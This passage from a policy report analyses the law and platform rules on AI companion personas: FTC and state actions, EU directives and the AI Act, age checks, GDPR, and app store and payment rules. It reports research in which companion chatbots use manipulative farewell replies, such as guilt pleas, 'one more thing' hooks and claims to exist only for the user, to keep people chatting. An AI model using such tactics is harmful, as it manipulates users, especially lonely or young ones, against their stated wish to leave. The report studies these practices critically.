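The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for five apps and excludes Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers had expected to behave differently. Including Flourish lowers the average to about 31%. The abstract describes the farewells as "real", but no human users took part in this test. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random. A character written as a jealous vampire, for example, may grab the user's arm because that is the story the user chose.

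An experiment with 1,161 American adults tested whether the tactics work. Each participant talked for 15 minutes to a companion the researchers had built, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. After the neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it said it existed only for them and begged them to stay, they stayed for an average of 42 seconds.

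Curiosity helped explain why people stayed longer after the "one more thing" message. Anger led people to send more messages and write more words, but it didn't explain the extra time. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of these effects. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

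A second experiment found that the "one more thing" message worked as well after a 5-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. In a third, 1,137 people read the goodbyes and rated an imaginary company. The needy and coercive messages made people more inclined to quit the app and to hold the company liable. The "one more thing" message had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Customers may therefore not complain about the most effective tactic.

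For an unfairness case, the study provides useful evidence that these messages keep people talking without giving them more enjoyment, but much weaker evidence of substantial injury, because the largest average effect was about 80 seconds and nobody lost money. The participants were also new to the companion. Guilt may matter more in a long relationship, since Knox and colleagues cite Replika users who described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion. Neither paper measured the harm a plea does to someone who has talked to the same persona for a year.

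De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the apps' replies to goodbyes came from developers' instructions, training for engagement or a side effect of fine-tuning. The founders of a small app might never have asked for such replies, since romantic dialogue used to train a model includes many scenes in which someone begs a lover to stay. Lack of intent isn't a defence to deception. The founders could run much the same audit before release by sending 200 simulated goodbyes and reading the replies. The result for Flourish suggests that a developer can eliminate the problem.

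### The FTC and the states

In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots (FTC, 2025). It ordered seven companies to provide information: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm, and inform users and parents. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. More than a year later, it doesn't appear to have published any findings or brought a case as a result.

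In January 2025 three organisations petitioned the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. They accused Luka of deceptive marketing and product design aimed at vulnerable people (Tech Justice Law Project, *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, 2025). *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026), published in August 2026, describes the same 67-page complaint, including its allegations of faked testimonials and manipulative sales prompts. Such a petition doesn't oblige the FTC to act, and no public case against Luka seems to have followed.

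Another coalition complained in June 2025 about characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that pose as therapists. According to Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* (2025), the coalition wrote to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states. The deception test suits false claims to hold a licence because they are easy to check.

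States have moved faster than the FTC. On 8 January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue an AI chatbot company when it sued Character Technologies, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. The state alleges that the company put profit before safety. Mills reports that the Texas attorney general is investigating Character.AI over allegedly deceptive mental health services for children. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, but over safety incidents rather than companions, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

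The FTC's recent choices suggest that it would rather pursue Mara's advert than Daniel's plea. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* describes a turn towards plain deception cases and away from broad theories of unfairness. The FTC also set aside its own order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. An analysis on Mondaq concludes that the agency still pursues false statements about AI products but now does less about capabilities that people might use to trick others. A case against someone who merely shares a manipulative character file therefore looks unlikely.

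In a draft policy statement of July 2026, the FTC suggested that AI developers are probably deceiving customers if, without clear disclosure, they steer a model's answers towards goals that users don't expect. Techdirt objects that such steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects, and that the FTC hasn't identified any deceived consumers. The objection is strong where the steering reflects a point of view, as with a chatbot that openly gives Catholic answers. It is weaker for a persona tuned to prevent cancellations, because the message is then part of a sale. The draft is about accuracy, however, which few people expect from a fictional character.

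### Fake messages and invented admirers

The closest precedents involve small companies that created fictional people. In 2014 JDI Dating, an English company that ran a group of dating sites, paid $616,165 to settle with the FTC. The company made up profiles, which it called "Virtual Cupids", and used them to send admiring messages to new members soon after they joined. Members had to pay before they could reply. A small symbol marked the fake profiles, but the FTC didn't consider that an adequate disclosure.

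NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, settled a similar case in 2024. The FTC alleged that it sent users computer-generated messages that seemed to come from people they knew, then sold them subscriptions by promising to reveal the senders. State AG Report notes that the settlement with the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office covered claims under ROSCA and children's privacy rules. It also bound two of NGL's co-founders, so running a small company doesn't necessarily protect its founders.

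JDI's and NGL's customers thought that a person had written to them, whereas most companion app users, such as someone who chooses Daniel from a menu of AI characters, know that nobody has. The precedents fit an app that leaves users unsure whether a person is writing. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky let human users message each other, sent dozens of notifications a day, and didn't make clear which came from people and which from AI characters. If a developer used such messages to sell subscriptions to people who thought they had a human admirer, the FTC could follow the JDI case closely.

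For a two-person company that makes AI companions, a ban on certain practices could matter more than a fine, because the company may not be able to pay much. The FTC's settlement with Air AI, a startup accused of deceiving small businesses, included an $18 million judgment, but CFO Dive reports that its operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford more. The order also banned them from selling business opportunities.

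### The European rules

The European Union has three separate laws that could apply to a manipulative persona, and a fourth is in preparation.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the most useful law for ordinary cases. It applies to traders, meaning people or companies acting for business purposes, and has no exemption for small ones. It bans misleading claims and omissions, as well as aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to push consumers into decisions they wouldn't otherwise make. If a trader could foresee that a practice would particularly affect people who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the test is its effect on an average member of that group.

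A court deciding whether a practice is aggressive considers whether the trader exploited a misfortune it knew about or imposed disproportionate barriers to ending a contract. Daniel's plea could fit both descriptions if the subscriber had told him about her divorce and he used it to stop her cancelling. The directive's list of practices that are always unfair includes telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. Daniel isn't the trader and has no livelihood, so this item probably doesn't cover him, but his plea works in much the same way.

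Article 25 of the Digital Services Act has limited relevance here. It forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and makes it public. A site where users publish characters qualifies, but an app that offers only private chats with its own characters doesn't. Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or assets of no more than €10 million. The subscription app's two founders, with revenue of about $480,000, are far below that limit. Article 25 also excludes anything already covered by the directive on unfair practices or EU data protection law.

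The AI Act has no such exemption. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but it doesn't list loneliness.

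The requirement of significant harm excludes most of what the two studies found. An unwanted extra month at $10 or 80 more seconds of chat is far too minor to qualify. A persona that persuaded a suicidal user to stop seeing her doctor by claiming that only the persona understood her would be a much more serious case. For a small company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, so the subscription app could be fined up to about $33,600.

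Rauh and colleagues suggest that dark patterns in companion apps may fall under Article 5, and recommend classifying AI services with strong potential to form relationships as high-risk. This classification would require safety checks before release and would address harm that builds up slowly, which Article 5 handles badly. However, the paperwork would be much harder for two founders to handle than for Replika.

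They also want the planned Digital Fairness Act to extend the list of unfair practices to generative AI. The European Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text, which often takes well over a year, so the act won't bind persona developers soon.

### Tests that need a trader or a sale

Some of these laws can apply to a persona even if it is free. In 2013 the FTC took action over a free Android flashlight app that was passing users' locations to advertisers, and its order named both the company and the man who ran it. That app made money from adverts, whereas the hobby website has no adverts, accounts or sales, and its developer loses $30 a month on it.

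| Rule | Who must comply | Does the user have to pay? | Does it cover the hobby website? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | People and businesses acting in commerce | No | Doubtful |
| ROSCA | Online sellers with automatic renewals | Yes | No |
| EU directive on unfair practices | Traders | No | Probably not |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, except small enterprises | No | No |
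| AI Act, Article 5 | Providers and users of AI systems | No | Unsettled, and only for significant harm |

The android's claim to be awake may therefore mislead visitors without breaking consumer law. Even if a state law applied, visitors could find it hard to sue. California's unfair competition law, for example, allows private lawsuits only by people who have lost money or property.

The hobbyist could become a trader gradually. A donation button that covers the hosting bill probably wouldn't make them one, but a paid tier with longer conversations would. In *Kamenova* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held that a woman with eight sale listings on a website wasn't automatically a trader. National courts must look at the whole activity, including whether it is organised, regular and intended to make a profit.

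The same reasoning applies to shared character files. An uploader who writes "she really loves you" on the download page and earns nothing is hard to describe as a trader. If the page also links to a paid version of the character, the free file is effectively an advertisement, and the uploader must be able to support its claims.

Local use involves no trader. The persona may still beg its user to stay, because the model has learned how such scenes usually go, but nobody earns anything if the user gives in. The user can also add an instruction to the character file telling the persona to say goodbye politely.

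## Age checks and data protection

The rules on what a persona may say to a child work only if the operator knows which users are children. Checking ages is harder than displaying a notice, because the operator has to learn something about every user, including adults who may not want their identity linked to their conversations with Mara.

### How a small developer can check ages

The cheapest age check is a signal from the user's device. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires makers of operating systems to provide one. When an adult sets up an account on a phone or computer, the system must ask for the age or birth date of the device's main user. An app can then request this information but receives only an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The act, as amended in September 2026 and reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856*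 (2026), does not require anyone to verify the age or birth date that the account holder enters.

An outside age-checking service gives stronger evidence. The developer sends the user to the service, which reports whether the user appears to be an adult. It might estimate age from a selfie, infer it from information linked to an email address or phone number, or compare the user with an identity document.

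Age estimates from selfies are imprecise. In a 2024 evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported an average error of about 3.1 years on visa application photos. A service that wants to keep out 17-year-olds therefore has to set its threshold well above 18, perhaps at 25, and ask adults who look younger than that for other proof of age.

Prices for age checks are hard to find, but in the litigation over Texas's age checks for pornographic websites, the trial court cited a cost of at least $40,000 per 100,000 checks, or 40 cents each. At that rate, the subscription app could check its 4,000 subscribers once for $1,600, though small customers may pay more per check. The hobby website has no accounts, so it would have to check returning visitors again. With 300 visitors a week, it would spend $120 a week on checks, or about $520 a month, compared with $30 a month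 for hosting.

California's official estimate is much higher. The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which concerns age checks on social media, puts the average first-year cost at $82,707 for operators with the largest possible user base. This figure is a poor guide to what a two-person company would pay. The department expects a minimal effect on small businesses overall, but accepts that they may face relatively higher costs until age-check providers compete for their business.

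The remaining option is to skip age checks and give every user the children's version. This requires collecting almost no personal data, but adults who subscribed for a romance would lose it.

### California: the signal first

SB 1119 offers operators all three approaches. Section 21811, in the text on GovBuddy, requires an operator to determine a user's age under the Digital Age Assurance Act. If it can't, it must rely on a determination under the state's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. Failing that, it must apply the children's protections to everyone. This section has no delayed start date, so the duty to determine ages presumably begins on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the duties that depend on age.

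The subscription app can use the signal. Its founders must request it when a user downloads and launches the app, and the law then treats them as knowing the user's age bracket, even if they ignore the signal. The same applies when a subscriber uses the same account on the app's website.

The founders aren't liable for a wrong signal if they make a good-faith effort to comply, or for a child who borrows an adult's phone. But if they have "clear and convincing" internal information that the signal is wrong, they must rely on that information instead. A company that stores every conversation could have such information. The act doesn't require the founders to search their database for signs that a subscriber is a child, but they would have a weak defense if a moderator had already read those signs.

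The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation of the signal rules and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

### What a website can use

The hobby website has no app, so the signal doesn't help it. The law firm ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) notes that a developer must request the signal when a user downloads and launches an application. A 2026 proposal would have extended the system to browsers and websites, but the legislature dropped it, according to the digital rights group EFF (2026), which welcomed the decision.

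If the android counts as a companion chatbot in California, the hobbyist must use the standard from the social media law or treat every visitor as a child. The state is still defining that standard. The California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026) describes the regulations as under review after a public comment period.

According to Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026), the draft would accept several kinds of evidence of age, including biological or behavioural signals, government identification, cryptographic techniques and verified information other than age. A cryptographic check can let someone prove that they are over 18 without revealing who they are, which would suit a companion website well if visitors had the necessary software.

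According to the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the draft would reject an "I am 18" button or a line in the terms of service because children can agree to either. It would also reject a card payment if minors can get the same kind of card, so the subscription app's $10 charge would be weak evidence of age. An operator could accept government identification but not require it as the only proof. The operator would also have to publish a report on how accurate its checks are and let users appeal.

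The Future of Privacy Forum found a possible gap in the draft regulation. The social media law lets operators use age data to comply with that law or another applicable law, but the draft omits the second purpose. Read strictly, the draft could stop an operator from using a social media age check to comply with SB 1119, even though SB 1119 refers operators to that check.

Treating every visitor as a child avoids these problems but creates others. The hobbyist would have to enforce the children's time limits, which is difficult without accounts because visitors can clear a counter stored in the browser. Before allowing an adult more time, the hobbyist would also need actual knowledge that the person wasn't a child, which would again require an age check.

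### New York: stronger proof

New York's S9051B requires operators to check users' ages before offering the features it bans for minors. Section 1804 of the act sets a temporary standard for these checks. An operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. The methods must reasonably guard against circumvention. An operator can accept a user's own word about their age only if they claim to be a minor. It must delete the information used to check age immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires it to keep it.

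The device signal probably isn't enough. An adult who sets up a phone enters their own age, so the signal passes on a self-reported age, which New York does not accept. The founders would therefore need an outside age check for their New York subscribers.

Section 1804 may govern for less than a month. It applies where detailed rules aren't yet in effect, and New York's rules for social media age checks start on 25 January 2027. S9051B requires methods that those rules permit. Section 1804 might still apply after they start, because it also refers to separate chatbot rules, which the attorney general doesn't appear to have issued.

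Under the social media rules, an age-check method may wrongly pass no more than 1% of children aged 8 to 13 and 15% of 17-year-olds, according to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). An accredited outside body must test and certify each method every year. Neither the founders nor the hobbyist could realistically build and certify their own method, so both would have to rent one.

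Tech Policy Press' *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* criticises New York's rules for setting no limit on how many adults a method may wrongly class as minors. An operator can therefore choose a strict, cheap method and leave misclassified adults to appeal. The rules do let an operator presume that a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it doesn't know the user to be a minor. California's draft takes the opposite approach, so a 19-year-old with an unreadable selfie could count as an adult in New York but not in California.

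| Evidence of age | California, SB 1119 | New York, S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Device signal | The first choice for apps | Probably not enough |
| "I am 18" button | Not under the draft rules | No |
| Selfie estimate | Yes, if reasonably effective | Yes, if the method meets the state's standard |
| Government identification | Yes, but not as the only method | Yes, with a second method |
| No check | Every user gets the children's protections | The operator must remove the banned features |

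### The GUARD Act and Australia's codes

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors in the United States. As introduced, it would also require anyone offering an AI chatbot to make every user open an account and to verify each user's age. Visitors could therefore no longer talk to the android anonymously, regardless of what she said.

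The GUARD Act doesn't appear to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) described a competing Senate measure as an obstacle. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals, some of them on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. If the GUARD Act hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

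Since March 2026, Australian industry codes have required age checks on AI companions that could expose children to sexually explicit or other restricted material. The national online safety regulator, eSafety, can enforce the codes, with a maximum penalty of A$49.5 million. The codes classify services mainly by risk, and they can cover foreign and free services.

The regulator has also shown interest in smaller services. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to four companion providers, asking how they protected children. The four were Character.AI, the companies behind Nomi and Chai, and Chub AI, a site where people share character files.

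The Australian duty depends on whether a persona can produce harmful material, whereas New York's also covers friendliness, memory and claims to be alive. If the android can't produce explicit or self-harm content, her developer has a good argument that Australia requires no age check, even if she claims to be alive. The Australian approach suits a small fictional project much better, but it does less to protect a teenager who becomes attached to a companion that produces no harmful material.

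### Data protection has no small-firm exemption

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers anyone who decides why and how to use personal data. It exempts small firms from some record-keeping but not from its main duties. California's general privacy law, by contrast, mostly applies to businesses with revenue above about $26 million or data on very large numbers of people.

The subscription app falls under the GDPR if its founders offer it to people in the EU, even from an office in Texas. A hobbyist in Lisbon is covered because they are based in the EU. Conversations with a companion often reveal a user's health, sex life or sexual orientation. The GDPR protects such data more strictly than other personal data, and a developer will usually need the user's explicit consent to process it. The developer also needs a clear privacy notice, reasonable security, a contract with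 the inference host and a way to delete a user's data on request.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has applied these rules to Replika. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop using Italian users' data. In its final decision, dated April 2025, the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it had no way of checking ages although it claimed to exclude minors. The Garante also tested the age checks that Luka later added and found them deficient. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

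Luka had the right to challenge the decision in an Italian court, but no ruling on an appeal appears to be public.

None of these failings is limited to large companies. A two-person team can easily copy a privacy notice from another site and write "18+" at the bottom of the page. The maximum GDPR fine for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the subscription app doesn't get the low cap that the AI Act gives small firms. But regulators must keep fines proportionate, and a fine near €20 million would be very hard to justify for a company with $480,000 in revenue.

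The GDPR exempts individuals who use data for purely personal or household activities. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a woman who put information about her fellow church volunteers on a public web page couldn't rely on the equivalent exemption in an earlier law. The hobbyist probably can't rely on the GDPR's exemption either, even though the site makes no money, because it handles messages from strangers.

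A shared character file usually contains no personal data, since the character is invented. That changes if the uploader modelled the character on a former girlfriend or trained the adapter on her messages. Keeping such a persona on a laptop may be exempt from data protection law as a household activity, but publishing it on a hub almost certainly isn't.

### Protecting children and exposing adults

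An age check is risky because it creates a record of who the user is, which someone could link to the user's chats. The check itself doesn't normally require anyone to read those chats. The Muah.ai leak exposed users' email addresses, and it would have been worse if it had also exposed passport scans.

In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity documents from about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the documents to review appeals over age. An appeals process that protects adults from wrong decisions can therefore create the collections of identity documents that critics fear.

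Some age checks use the chats. New York's rules allow operators to infer age from a user's existing activity on a platform, and on a companion app most of that activity is intimate conversation. A subscriber who has written about her divorce might reasonably prefer to show her driving licence rather than have the developer run a program over those messages to estimate her age.

EFF (2026), in a letter opposing an earlier version of the amendments to California's signal law, argued that all age checks are easy to circumvent, expose people to data breaches and discourage anonymous speech. The Business Council similarly objected that an earlier version of New York's bill would force operators to collect sensitive data about adults. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, regards age verification as an ineffective approach borrowed from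 social media laws and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

The privacy organisation EPIC (2026) disagrees and supports California's draft rules, whose principles it considers protective of both privacy and free speech. In comments on New York's social media rules, EPIC (2025) proposed switching off restricted features for everyone and checking the ages of only those users who ask to turn them on. A companion app could do the same by offering every new user a friendly character without romance or long-term memory. Only adults who wanted those features would have to prove their age, which means far fewer people would hand over any data.

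A check that stops most 13-year-olds is useful, even though the critics are right that some teenagers will get past any check. New York's own error limits allow for this. Parental controls also depend on someone identifying the child's account. The privacy objection is stronger, but how strong depends on the product. The subscription app already holds its customers' conversations and account details, so a check that returns only "adult" and deletes the evidence adds little risk. Its founders would protect users more by storing fewer chats. The hobby website has almost no information about its visitors, and a check would create a link to their identities. Removing the restricted features or blocking visitors from New York may protect privacy better and cost the hobbyist less.

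### Why local use has neither a check nor a data holder

When a user runs a persona locally, there is no operator, so nobody has a duty to check the user's age under the California or New York companion laws. The GDPR's household exemption covers the user. The people who supplied the model, the character file and the chat program never receive the conversations, so they have no conversation data to protect, leak or hand over.

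California's signal law comes closest to covering this case. The developer of the free chat program may have to request the age signal if a website that counts as an app store distributes the program. But the law doesn't itself forbid children to use the program. It exempts operating systems whose licences let people copy, modify and redistribute them, such as most versions of Linux. It also excludes stores for add-ons that run only inside another program, and a character file resembles such an add-on.

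Running the model locally gives an adult who is embarrassed about having an AI partner the best privacy available, but it also lets a determined 14-year-old with a gaming PC have a companion with no age limit. A parent who manages the computer can block the chat program or the model download, but has no operator to complain to if the child finds another copy.

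## Rules of app stores, payment firms and model hubs

Most small persona developers will never hear from a regulator, but unless they work entirely on their own computers, they depend on other companies for customers, money, storage or computing. Each company has its own rules and can enforce them by ending its service, without going to court first.

*Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) describes Seewa AI, a companion website that Noé Campo built in three weeks and runs alone from Paris. When reporters spoke to him, the site had nearly 400 users and brought in about $100 a month from subscriptions at $12.49 or $24.99, which suggests between four and eight paying customers. Campo finds users through more than 40 Reddit pages and Discord servers. A regulator could easily overlook a site this small, but the site would lose its income if its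 payment firm dropped it, and much of its audience if Reddit and Discord barred its promotion.

### What Apple and Google forbid

Apple will soon classify every romantic persona as adult content. By 12 January 2027, every developer must declare whether an app has "Dating and Relationships" features, and any app that does will carry a minimum rating of 18+. The rule appears on Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, and Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026) dates the announcement to 2 November 2026.

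Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* has a category for any lasting character that has romantic or sexual conversations with the user, even if it only follows a script. The characters Mara and Daniel therefore make the whole subscription app 18+, even if most of its other characters only play chess. There is no separate category for claims to be conscious, so the android's speeches about waking up probably wouldn't affect an app's rating if she moved to one from her website.

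Apple allows "erotic or sensual dialog" in 18+ apps but won't publish an app with any graphic sexual content. The developer may still offer such an app on a website or an alternative marketplace. Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, in their April 2026 wording, also prohibit explicit sexual material "intended to stimulate erotic rather than aesthetic or emotional feelings". Developers have to work out where sensual dialogue ends and prohibited material begins. As general advice on what goes too far, the guidelines quote a Supreme Court justice's line, "I'll know it when I see it".

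Some of the guidelines could also apply to claims about a persona's inner life. An app's subtitle can't contain "unverifiable product claims", and "Truly awake" can fairly be described as one. Misleading marketing, even outside the store, is grounds for removing the app and closing the developer's account. These rules cover how a developer presents an app, so they don't clearly apply to what Mara says in a private chat.

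Apple also requires apps that let users publish characters to have a filter for objectionable material, a reporting tool, published contact details and a way to block abusive users. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reports that since June Apple can also demand a plan for improving compliance when it finds prohibited content, and may remove the app if the response is inadequate. The next revision, which Mendes's *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (2026) dates to 16 October, explicitly added sexual images of people made without their consent, including AI-generated ones, to the material that such apps must prevent and remove.

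Under the June revision, Apple may also reject apps that are "indistinguishable from what's already widely available". Its examples include dating and fortune-telling apps but not companion apps. The stores already have almost 500 companion apps, however, so Apple could well raise this objection if two founders submit another customisable girlfriend app.

Google makes developers responsible for what their generative AI apps produce, and its policy expressly covers apps with a chatbot as a central feature. Its examples of violations include content that encourages self-harm and AI apps "primarily intended to be sexually gratifying". The word "primarily" may allow a companion that is sometimes sexual, but the policy's explanation doesn't specify how much sexual content is allowed. Google's *AI-Generated Content* also requires a tool that lets users report offensive output without leaving the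 app. Adding the tool is a modest job for a small team, but someone also has to read the reports.

### What app review misses

App reviewers test a product before it goes on sale, but most of a persona's lines are generated afterwards. A reviewer can talk to Daniel for ten minutes on a demo account without learning how he responds to a suicidal user after three months. Because the founders run the model on their own servers, they can also rewrite his character file or swap in a less restrained model the day after approval, without changing the app on the phone. Apple's October revision made the ban on adding undisclosed features after approval a separate guideline, with expulsion from the developer programme as a possible penalty, but Apple still has to discover the change.

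Rauh and colleagues audited five apps, all of which they found by searching Google Play. They found that erotica was common, and one screenshot shows character descriptions suggesting incest on Linky's opening screen, which a reviewer could have seen without a long conversation. These findings don't prove that any of the five broke Google's rule, since a companion can contain erotica without being primarily for sexual gratification.

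Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* found crude imitations of at least a dozen well-known people on Linky, along with advertising that invited users to build digital girlfriends resembling "a friend, colleague, or ex". The app had more than 10 million downloads on Google Play and took in about $700,000 in a month through the two stores. A store that earns commission on those sales has a financial reason not to scrutinize the app closely.

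Researchers have tested the stores more systematically on "nudify" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes and go through the same review as companion apps. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 47 of them in Apple's store, and Apple said it had removed 24, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. Apple removed 15 apps after the group and Bloomberg News identified them, according to a further report by the group, *Dangerous by Design*. Neither store answered the group's question about what it does with revenue from apps that break its rules. In July, Pal (2026) reported in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* that more removals had followed legal action against Apple.

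Apple says that last year it kept more than 150,000 apps with safety problems from reaching customers and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These figures cover only what Apple caught and don't list companion apps separately.

Apple's removal of Talkie in November 2026 is the clearest recent case involving a companion app. Talkie, owned by the Chinese company MiniMax, lets users create characters and talk to them. It had 11 million monthly users, according to Sorace's *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026) describes it as once MiniMax's biggest source of revenue. Australia's ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism collected accounts from parents who had found sexual and verbally abusive conversations between their children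 and Talkie's characters, then asked Apple for comment. Apple removed the app worldwide, citing sexual content.

Thousands of children had reportedly used Talkie despite its 18+ rating in both stores, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). That week the app was still on Google Play, where it had more than 50 million downloads. Parental controls can act on an adult rating, and stores are also starting to send apps age signals. But a rating alone doesn't stop a child whose phone lacks those controls.

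### How a card company can change a website

When someone buys a subscription on a website, the payment goes through a processor such as Stripe and a bank that handles card payments for merchants. Visa and Mastercard set rules for these banks, which pass them down to the processor and the website. A persona developer may therefore lose the ability to accept card payments because of a rule in a contract between the card network and the bank.

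Mastercard's rule 5.12.7 prohibits transactions that are illegal or that, in Mastercard's sole discretion, "may damage the goodwill of the Corporation or reflect negatively on the Marks". The rule's examples include patently offensive material that lacks serious artistic value. Mastercard also requires banks to make sure adult websites check the age and consent of people shown in sexual content. This requirement fits photographs much better than written role play, because fictional characters have no identity documents. Many ordinary processors refuse adult businesses altogether. Stripe, for instance, has long barred pornography and other content meant for sexual gratification, including written material.

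A small developer can use a processor that specialises in "high-risk" merchants, but it will charge more and may demand a cash reserve. A developer that sells subscriptions only through the app stores needs no processor, because the stores collect the money, but it then depends on Apple and Google for both customers and income.

In April 2025 Civitai, a hub for sharing image models and small adapters, tightened its rules to satisfy payment firms. It banned themes such as incest and self-harm and restricted other adult material. Its card processor left anyway in May. Civitai told users that payment companies regarded AI sites with user-made adult content as high-risk, even when the content was lawful and moderated. On 23 May Civitai banned models and images depicting real people, including non-sexual ones.

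Civitai also mentioned new laws on deepfakes, so payment firms may not have been the only cause of the May ban. Still, within about a month the site stopped hosting categories of material it had allowed for years. Some of that material was very harmful. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models for imitating identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads. About 96% of the models depicted women. But the April rules also covered invented characters, who can't be victims of a deepfake.

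### Hubs, hosts and files that come back

Hugging Face, the largest general model hub, bans sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts. Uploaders can mark lawful adult material as "not for all audiences". A fictional girlfriend who claims to be conscious breaks none of these rules. A sexual character file based on the uploader's former girlfriend, with her name and private messages in it, probably breaks the rule on consent.

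Hubs rely heavily on user reports because nobody can read every uploaded file. When a report succeeds, the hub can hide the page, block downloads or close the uploader's account. In 2022 Hugging Face acted against GPT-4chan, an open-weight language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned on posts from a forum known for abuse. The hub first restricted access and then disabled downloads. People had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

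After Civitai banned models of real people, 404 Media found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. The count covers only image models, and it doesn't show what share of the removed models reappeared because it doesn't include the total Civitai deleted. No comparable count seems to exist for character files, but they should be easier to restore, because a two-page description fits in a forum post and an adapter of perhaps 100 megabytes can go through any ordinary file-sharing service.

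Removal still matters for people who would never have gone looking for the file, because it takes away the search listing, download count, reviews and one-click installation. Civitai's users had to organise to save what they wanted, and a curious 15-year-old may not make that effort, though a determined collector will.

An inference host has more control over a live persona because the model runs on its machines. If the android's host closes the hobbyist's account, she stops replying at once. But a host that doesn't store prompts can learn about her only from a complaint or an automatic filter, and customers often choose such a host because it doesn't read their conversations. Hosts also don't generally object to fiction, since role play accounted for about half of the open-weight traffic on OpenRouter.

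Developers can also avoid depending on a single host by letting users connect their own models. If a host cancels one user's account, everyone else can keep using the site. Minh Luong designed the persona site OpenCharacter to work this way. Users could even connect models without safety training, which Luong told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism would "pretty much say anything". Luong said the site had 100,000 users.

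### Copyright and likeness notices

A company that owns a famous character can get a chatbot imitating it removed more easily than a regulator can get a harmful chatbot removed. In September 2025 Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it take down chatbots based on characters such as Elsa and Darth Vader. Disney complained of infringement and harm to its reputation, citing research in which chatbots with its characters' names had behaved badly towards child accounts. Character.AI removed many of them that month and said that rights holders decide how people may interact with their characters. Reporters could still find a few, including Percy Jackson and Hannah Montana.

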